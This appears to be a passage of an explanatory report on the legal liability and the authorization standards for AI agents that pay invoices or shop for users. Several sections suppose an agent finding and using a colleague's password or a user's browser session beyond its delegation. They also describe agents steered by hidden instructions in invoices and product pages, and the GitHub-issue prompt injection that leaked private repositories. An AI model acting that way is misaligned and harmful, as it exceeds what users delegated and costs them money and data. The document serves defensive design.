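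If a payer in the EU denies authorizing a payment, her bank has to prove that she did, and a record that someone used her credential isn't necessarily enough. She still bears the whole loss if she acted fraudulently or if she failed, intentionally or through gross negligence, to protect her credentials. Courts would have to decide whether giving an agent her banking password was grossly negligent. A business may agree with its bank to waive some of these protections, so Alice's company might not have them.

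Goodwin sees the largest gap in disputes between users and the companies that supply their agents. Suppose an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that a usable connection was an obvious condition, and the supplier could answer that she never mentioned it. American courts would have to settle this under general common-law principles, based on what she said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive.

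### A hijacked agent and a false accusation

If the €9,000 went to an attacker whose invoice contained hidden instructions, none of the four logs would show this, so the auditor would need the text of the invoice and the agent's transcript.

The model law would attribute the agent's action to the company. An optional article might help the company, because it prevents the other party from relying on an action if that party knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. According to the guide, the article covers interference by third parties. An attacker who wrote the hidden instructions would have known, so he could not enforce the resulting contract, but the company would still have to find him to recover the money. If text on a product page had led the agent to order a laptop from an honest shop, the shop could probably rely on the order.

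If the bank followed the agreed procedure, it is unlikely to refund the company under Article 4A. A consumer would have a better argument under Regulation E. She could argue that the attacker initiated the transfer through her agent without authority, and that she never gave him her credentials. The bank could reply that the payment came from software she had deliberately given access to her account.

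Suppose instead that no outsider was involved. Alice approved the €9,000 payment to a friend's sham company herself, and she blames the agent. If the agent normally works in her session, the log is consistent with both her story and the truth. If it works by delegation, her own payment has no actor claim, which contradicts her story, but only if the agent had no other way to pay. If it also ran on a laptop where she was logged in, she could say that it had used her browser. Delegation therefore gives the company reliable evidence only if the company also stops the agent from using her session.

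Shoppers, too, have an incentive to blame their agents. Regulation Z lets a cardholder dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and Goodwin expects some people to use this right when they just dislike what the agent chose. The merchant usually bears the loss, and it can lose its payment processor if it has too many disputes. Goodwin advises agent suppliers to record what the user reviewed and authorized, when, and under what conditions, and says a ticked box is not enough. A signed purchase mandate could provide stronger evidence.

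### Should the user answer for everything she lets in?

A simpler rule would make the user responsible for whatever happens through the access she gave an agent. She chose to use the agent, she benefits from it, and she would be more careful if she had to pay for its mistakes. She would also have much less reason to blame the agent falsely, since she would pay either way. Existing law tends to favor this approach. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system does.

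This is a sensible starting point, because a supplier who deals honestly with Alice's company shouldn't have to investigate its software. But users can do little about some of the largest risks. Alice can't see white text on a white background or examine the model, whereas the agent's supplier can restrict what the agent does and the accounting system's supplier can limit the agent's payments. If the user always bore the final loss, these software suppliers would have less reason to take precautions. Alice's company should therefore be able to recover money from a software supplier at fault, which requires a record of what went wrong.

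Limits on liability can also help a new technology spread. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the limits Congress set in 1978 with giving consumers the confidence to use electronic payments. Its praise is more credible because banks bear some of the cost of those limits.

People also need a way to challenge what an agent did in their name. Surapani and colleagues require that an agent's action be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and be something a person can contest afterwards. They find that few documented systems reliably meet all three conditions.

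The simple rule that users are responsible for whatever they let into their accounts also depends on knowing what they let in. Alice gave access to the agent, but not to a thief who copied her session cookie. If the agent found Ben's password in a spreadsheet, Ben gave access to no one. When the log contains only a user's name, the company can't tell these cases apart, so the rule ends up making users responsible for anything done under their names.

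## Delegated authority as a remedy and its limits

The company can tell Alice's payments from her agent's if the agent has its own identity and there is a record of what she allowed it to do. Delegation can provide both, but it takes more than an actor claim in a token. Someone also has to ask Alice for her consent, limit the authority she delegates, protect the token, and decide which payments still need her approval.

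### Alice's invoices by delegation

Token exchange under RFC 8693 can produce a token that names both Alice and the agent, but the standard doesn't specify how a user consents to a particular agent. In *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, Senarath and Dissanayaka (2025), who both work for the identity software company WSO2, propose a way to add this consent to an ordinary OAuth login.

Suppose the company registers the invoice agent at its login server with its own identifier and key. The agent may approve payments of up to €500 by itself. Anything larger, up to Alice's limit of €10,000, needs her confirmation. The work then goes as follows:

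1. The agent tells the app it runs in that it needs to read and pay Alice's invoices. The app tries the accounting system, which refuses because the app has no suitable token.
2. The app sends Alice's browser to the login server with a list of the permissions it wants and a field, "requested_actor", that names the invoice agent.
3. Alice logs in. A consent screen shows her the app, the agent and the permissions, and she agrees.
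4. The login server gives the app a short-lived code that works once, and only for Alice, this app and this agent.
5. The app returns the code together with an actor token, which proves the agent's identity. The login server checks that this is the agent Alice agreed to.
6. The login server issues an access token with Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor. In the draft's example it lasts an hour.
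7. The app tries again. The accounting system checks the token's signature, expiry time and permissions, and whether it accepts this agent for this task.
8. The agent approves an invoice for €420, and the accounting system pays it. When the agent tries to approve the one for €4,200, the accounting system holds the payment and sends the payee, account number and amount to Alice's phone. She confirms with her fingerprint, which the agent can't supply.

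The first seven steps follow the draft, and the confirmation is an addition. For agents that run without a browser, Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* suggests Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, an existing OpenID standard that sends confirmation requests to the person's own device.

The draft requires less than Alice's company would want. The login server "may" show a consent screen, so it could issue the code without asking her. The example token is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it could use it. The draft doesn't cover how the agent obtains and protects its actor token, although the whole flow depends on that token. Its permissions are ordinary scopes such as "write:calendar", so Alice approves a specific agent without specifying the task.

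It is not a standard either. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, the body that publishes most internet standards, and a draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. Senarath and Dissanayaka last revised theirs in August 2025, and it expired on 26 February 2026. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) continued the work in July with *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, which proposes combining several OAuth extensions to cover evidence of consent and delegation through several agents. That is also an individual draft, so a company that builds this flow today has to settle some details for itself.

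### Narrower permissions, bound tokens and signed instructions

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can supply the missing task. An ordinary scope such as "payments.approve" is either granted or not. The extension lets the app ask for a permission with details, which might look like this for a day's invoices:

```json
{
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "invoice_payment",
    "actions": ["approve"],
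    "batch": "2026-10-07",
    "payee": "account_on_file",
    "max_each": "500.00",
    "max_total": "30000.00",
    "currency": "EUR"
  }]
}
```

Most of these fields are invented, because the extension lets whoever runs the service define them. With only the €500 limit, a malfunctioning agent could send out €150,000 in half an hour. The total limit reduces that to €30,000 for the whole day. But the token doesn't change as the agent spends money, so the accounting system has to keep a running total and tie it to Alice's consent rather than to the token. Otherwise the agent would get another €30,000 with each hourly token, or €240,000 over an eight-hour day.

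Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, or DPoP, protects against token theft by tying a token to a key. The agent's software creates a pair of keys, and the login server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the software signs a short proof with the private key. The proof contains the web address, the time and a unique number. The accounting system checks the signature against the key identified in the token, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it. NIST says DPoP can mitigate many kinds of token theft, for both people and software. But the proof doesn't cover the amount or the payee, so it doesn't protect against a steered agent.

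Transaction Tokens carry information about a request between the services that handle it. An accounting system, for example, may include an invoice service, a payment service and a connection to the bank. When the agent's request arrives, the invoice service can obtain a short-lived signed token which records that the invoice agent is approving invoice 4822, for €420, on Alice's behalf. The payment service can then identify the agent and refuse a request for €4,200 from a faulty or compromised service. This closes one gap described earlier, where a later exchange removes the agent's name, at least within one organisation's systems, but it can't correct a request that was wrong when it arrived.

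For shopping, Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed mandates. Suppose Alice wants a laptop for at most €500 by Friday. Her device signs a statement of those conditions, and the agent presents it with the order. A shop that receives an order for €900 can see that it exceeds the mandate. According to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, the newest version, 0.2, lets an agent buy things while the user is away, on instructions she authorized beforehand. Google and Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent, a log of what a user told an agent to do and when, designed so that nobody can alter it afterwards.

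A mandate's usefulness in a dispute depends on what the user wrote. "A flight to Rome for under €300" would not settle a dispute over a one-hour connection, but "at least two hours between flights" would. A mandate also doesn't show why the agent chose a particular €480 laptop, and the reason may have been hidden text on the product page.

If the agent can use the key that signs mandates, it can sign its own mandates. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells face verification, made a similar point about passkeys at a conference reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. iProov has released open-source software that checks for a live face instead.

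### When the agent passes work on

Suppose the invoice agent asks another agent to check whether a supplier's details on invoice 4821 are correct. The checking agent needs to read the invoice but not pay it, so its token should allow much less than the invoice agent's.

| | Permissions | Limit per payment | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | All 60 | €10,000 | As long as she has the job |
| Invoice agent | Read invoices, look up purchase orders, approve payments | €500 without confirmation | 1 hour |
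| Checking agent | Read invoice 4821 | No payments | 5 minutes |

The invoice agent exchanges its own token at the login server for one like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "login-server",
  "aud": "accounting-system",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "invoices.read:4821",
  "exp": 1791364740,
  "act": {
    "sub": "checking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
  }
}
```

Kalyanasundaram, who also works for WSO2, states the principle that delegation can only narrow authority and never widen it. The login server can apply this at each exchange. If Pₖ is the set of permissions in the current token and R is the set that the next agent requests, the new token should contain

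Pₖ₊₁ = Pₖ ∩ R.

An agent that requests permission to change bank details would not get it, because the invoice agent never had that permission. After any number of exchanges, the last agent has at most the permissions Alice gave the first one.

Narrowing also depends on the invoice agent requesting a new token. It could instead pass its own token to the checking agent, which could then approve payments. DPoP makes this harder because the checking agent can't use the token unless it can also use the invoice agent's key.

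If the checking agent belongs to another company, the two may not share a login server that can apply the rule. WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, says NIST's concept paper treats such delegation chains as an open question, and it advises anyone who depends on long ones to "expect to pioneer".

### Why revocation can lag

Suppose Alice withdraws her consent at 09:20 because the agent is behaving oddly. The login server stops issuing tokens, but the agent's current token may be valid until 10:00. A service can check a signed token's signature and expiry time without contacting the login server. This makes the check fast, but the accounting system may have no record of the withdrawal. Senarath and Dissanayaka require receiving services to reject revoked tokens but don't specify how a service should detect that a token has been revoked.

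The accounting system could check every request with the login server. This would stop the agent almost at once, but each request would take longer, and nobody could use the system if the login server failed. Shorter token lifetimes are a simpler compromise. At 600 payments an hour and €500 each, with no limit on the total, an agent with a fresh one-hour token could pay out €300,000 after Alice had withdrawn her consent. With a five-minute token, it could pay out €25,000.

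Chains can make the delay longer. If a second company's login server doesn't know about Alice's withdrawal, it may accept a token just before it expires and issue another. For n tokens with lifetimes T₁ to Tₙ, access could continue for nearly

T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ.

With three one-hour tokens, the delay is almost three hours. If no token may outlast the one it came from, the delay is at most one hour. Kalyanasundaram recommends that removing an agent also remove the agents it created and everything it delegated to them. To do this, the login server needs a record of every token that came from the first one, but when a chain crosses several companies, nobody might have the complete record.

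The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a separate NIST request. It lists calls from Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others for agent identities that a company can revoke at machine speed. Even immediate revocation wouldn't recover a payment that the bank had already sent.

### What the remedies do against each threat

The table assumes that the company uses all of these measures and that its accounting system enforces them.

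| Threat | Prevented by | Limited by | Only recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the agent's token | DPoP, unless the thief can also use the key | Narrow permissions, short lifetimes, confirmation of large payments | Actor claim, which wrongly shows the agent |
| An invoice steers the agent | Nothing | Narrow permissions, confirmation | Actor claim, Transaction Token |
| The agent does something unwanted within its permissions | Nothing | Limits on amounts, confirmation | Actor claim, signed mandate |
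| The agent finds and uses Ben's password | Nothing | Confirmation by Ben | Nothing, as the log names only Ben |
| The agent works in Alice's browser session | Nothing | Confirmation, if Alice's own payments also need it | Nothing, as the log names only Alice |
| The log doesn't show who acted | Actor claim, with Transaction Tokens for internal services | Signed mandate, which shows what Alice allowed | – |

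Narrow permissions completely stop some steered actions, such as a change of bank details. But a dishonest supplier who is already on file could send a €480 invoice with hidden text meant to persuade the agent that the invoice matches an old purchase order. Because the token is genuine, the key is correct, the amount is below the limit and the account is on file, the accounting system would pay without requesting Alice's confirmation.

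In May 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack that shows how much the protection from narrow permissions depends on the task. They put instructions in a public GitHub issue, a kind of bug report. An AI assistant connected to GitHub through MCP read the issue and leaked data from the user's private repositories. Kalyanasundaram argues that narrower, single-purpose tokens would have blunted the attack even though the assistant followed the planted instructions. That is right if the user only wanted help with the public project, because the assistant would have had no access to the private repositories. If the task had required code from both, the token would have had to cover both, and the same instructions could have worked.

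An agent that uses Ben's password or Alice's browser session isn't using its own token. Confirmation still helps in these cases if the accounting system requires it for every large payment, including those Alice makes herself.

### Services that don't check the agent's name

The company's €500 limit for agents works only if the accounting system reads the actor claim, and many services were not designed to read it. McGuinness says that login servers and receiving services have no common way to signal that they support the claim, and that such gaps force companies to rely on proprietary conventions.

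It is unknown how many services ignore the claim, and there is little evidence of how widely delegation is used. FusionAuth, which makes login software, has added token exchange under RFC 8693 and advertises it for agents that act for users. Companies can therefore buy software for delegation, but this doesn't show how many use it or whether those that do have fewer incidents.

A company that can't change its accounting system can put a gateway in front of it. Kalyanasundaram proposes one for MCP that authenticates the agent, checks each tool against a policy, confirms the user's delegation and logs the call. NIST also points to the OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN, a standard way for software to request a decision from a separate policy server, which would let the company write its €500 rule once for several systems. The gateway helps only if the agent has no other route to the accounting system,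 because an agent that can open the system in Alice's browser can bypass the gateway by accident.

### Approvals that become a habit

Asking Alice to confirm anything a permission doesn't cover may produce too many requests for her to review carefully. Suppose the agent handles 170 invoices a day and a fifth of them exceed €500. Alice would get 34 requests a day, more than the thirty invoices she used to approve herself. She may well start clicking "allow" by reflex, the habit that NIST warns about. Such an approval is in one respect worse than none, because the log will record that Alice agreed.

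The company could raise the threshold to €5,000. If 3% of invoices exceed that, she would get about five requests a day and could read each one carefully. But the agent could then pay out ten times as much without her approval, up to €1.5 million in half an hour, so the company would also need a limit on total payments.

The draft by Senarath and Dissanayaka could add to the number of consent requests. When an agent tries something its token doesn't allow, the accounting system refuses, and the app sends Alice back to the consent screen to grant the missing permission. This is convenient when she forgot something. But if text in an invoice causes the agent to try to change bank details, the refusal that should have stopped it instead leads the app to ask Alice for permission, when she is used to agreeing.

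As an alternative, NIST mentions a "flight plan", in which the user approves a set of actions beforehand. Alice could see a list of the day's 34 larger invoices, with payees, account numbers and amounts, and confirm them together. The accounting system would pay those and refuse anything else. She might still skim the list, but a new account number would stand out more in a table than in the twentieth pop-up of the day. An invoice that arrives later would need separate approval.

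Forrest said some people already have over a hundred agents working for them. At five requests each, a hundred agents would make 500 requests a day. Live face checks would not solve this, since 34 a day would probably tire Alice faster than 34 clicks.

### What traceability reveals

Every service that receives a token naming Alice and her agent learns who she is and which software she uses. If the invoice agent calls an outside supplier's system, nested actor claims may also reveal how the company divides its work and whose products it has bought. A signed mandate can cost Alice money, because a shop that can read that she will pay up to €500 has little reason to offer her the laptop for €430.

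The company can reduce this without giving up attribution. Its login server can give each outside service a different identifier for Alice, so two shops can't combine their records of her. A mandate could let the shop verify that the price is acceptable without revealing the maximum. The full chain can stay in the company's own log, with a deletion date and a rule about who may read it. The log holds more about Alice than the old one did, because it records what she asked for as well as what she approved. A manager could easily use it to monitor her.

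### When the machinery isn't worth it

For some agents, delegation is more work than the risk justifies. In *To impersonate, or not to impersonate?*, a blog post for people who build agent infrastructure, usize (2026) writes that delegation requires at least a separate identity for the agent, a service that issues tokens and a system for deciding on policies. A developer could instead pass the user's own OAuth token to the agent, or give the agent its own access, and usize says "this can be fine".

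According to the post, delegation becomes necessary when a rule has the form "Alice may, or may not, use this resource through this agent". For example, a company may let only some employees use a new agent to change personnel records, even if others may change those records by hand. Or Alice may share a document with Bob, who can edit it himself and discuss it with her agent, but the agent shouldn't edit it at his request. A service can't enforce either rule if it identifies only the person or only the agent.

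Alice's company fails this test for simplicity because it limits the agent to €500 and Alice to €10,000. Someone whose agent only summarises her own calendar has no separate rule for it, so she can give it an OAuth token that only reads the calendar, which is far safer than giving it her password. The test leaves out attribution, though. A company may have the same rules for Alice and her agent and still want to know which of them made a payment.

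### The dispute over existing standards

In its August post, NIST calls today's identity standards and practices the foundation for future agent protocols. Kalyanasundaram agrees and would add a new mechanism only when existing standards can't meet a need. The identity industry has spent about twenty years finding and fixing the weaknesses of delegated access, and a new system would have to go through that again. At the conference covered by Biometric Update, Galluzzo said that respondents to NIST were divided between evolution and revolution, with more favoring evolution. Many of them sell or maintain the existing standards, so their preference is better evidence of what the industry is likely to do than of what would work best.

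In late October, Booth (2026), two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Under these principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. What an agent is permitted to do should be separate from what it decides to try, and it must not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

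The principles come from a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which has also released a summary of the comments on its February concept paper. The centre invites feedback on a rolling basis on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now have to use for AI). It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example systems. Galluzzo said the centre usually starts such work when standards are more mature.

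The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on the consumer side. In April it announced two working groups, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue on online payments* (2026). One, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, will define how users delegate to agents without exposing their credentials, and the boundary between a user's actions and an agent's. The other, chaired by Mastercard and Visa, will develop AP2 and Verifiable Intent, which their makers have contributed. In August, NIST described FIDO's work on credentials for agents as in its early phases. A month later, FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that who or what is behind an agent's transaction remained unresolved.

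Critics doubt that better identity will be enough. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the identity layer being built for agents will let a website identify who is making a request but not decide whether to allow it. An unsigned comment under NIST's August post makes the same objection: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." Another reader adds that an agent may switch tools or hand work to another agent after it is authorized, so that each step is valid but the steps together no longer match what the user wanted. The security company Hushmesh, which is promoting its own design, calls in the same comments for a new architecture, because anyone who accepts an agent from another organisation also has to trust that organisation's staff, keys and infrastructure.

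The critics are right that the payment to the dishonest supplier passes every check. But some limits on how an agent uses its access can be rewritten as limits on the access itself. For example, ordinary software can enforce a rule that the agent may pay only invoices that match a purchase order. NIST's principles rely on this approach when they separate permissions from the agent's decisions, though each such rule also gives up some automation.

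To check directly whether a payment is what Alice wanted, a system has to compare it with something. If it uses conditions she signed, it is still applying a permission, though a detailed one. If it asks a second language model to judge, the same malicious invoice may mislead that model too. If it asks Alice, it uses up some of her limited attention. Written conditions can cover most of what matters when an agent pays known suppliers. They are much less useful when Alice asks an agent to find her a good laptop, because she may not know what she would have objected to until it arrives.
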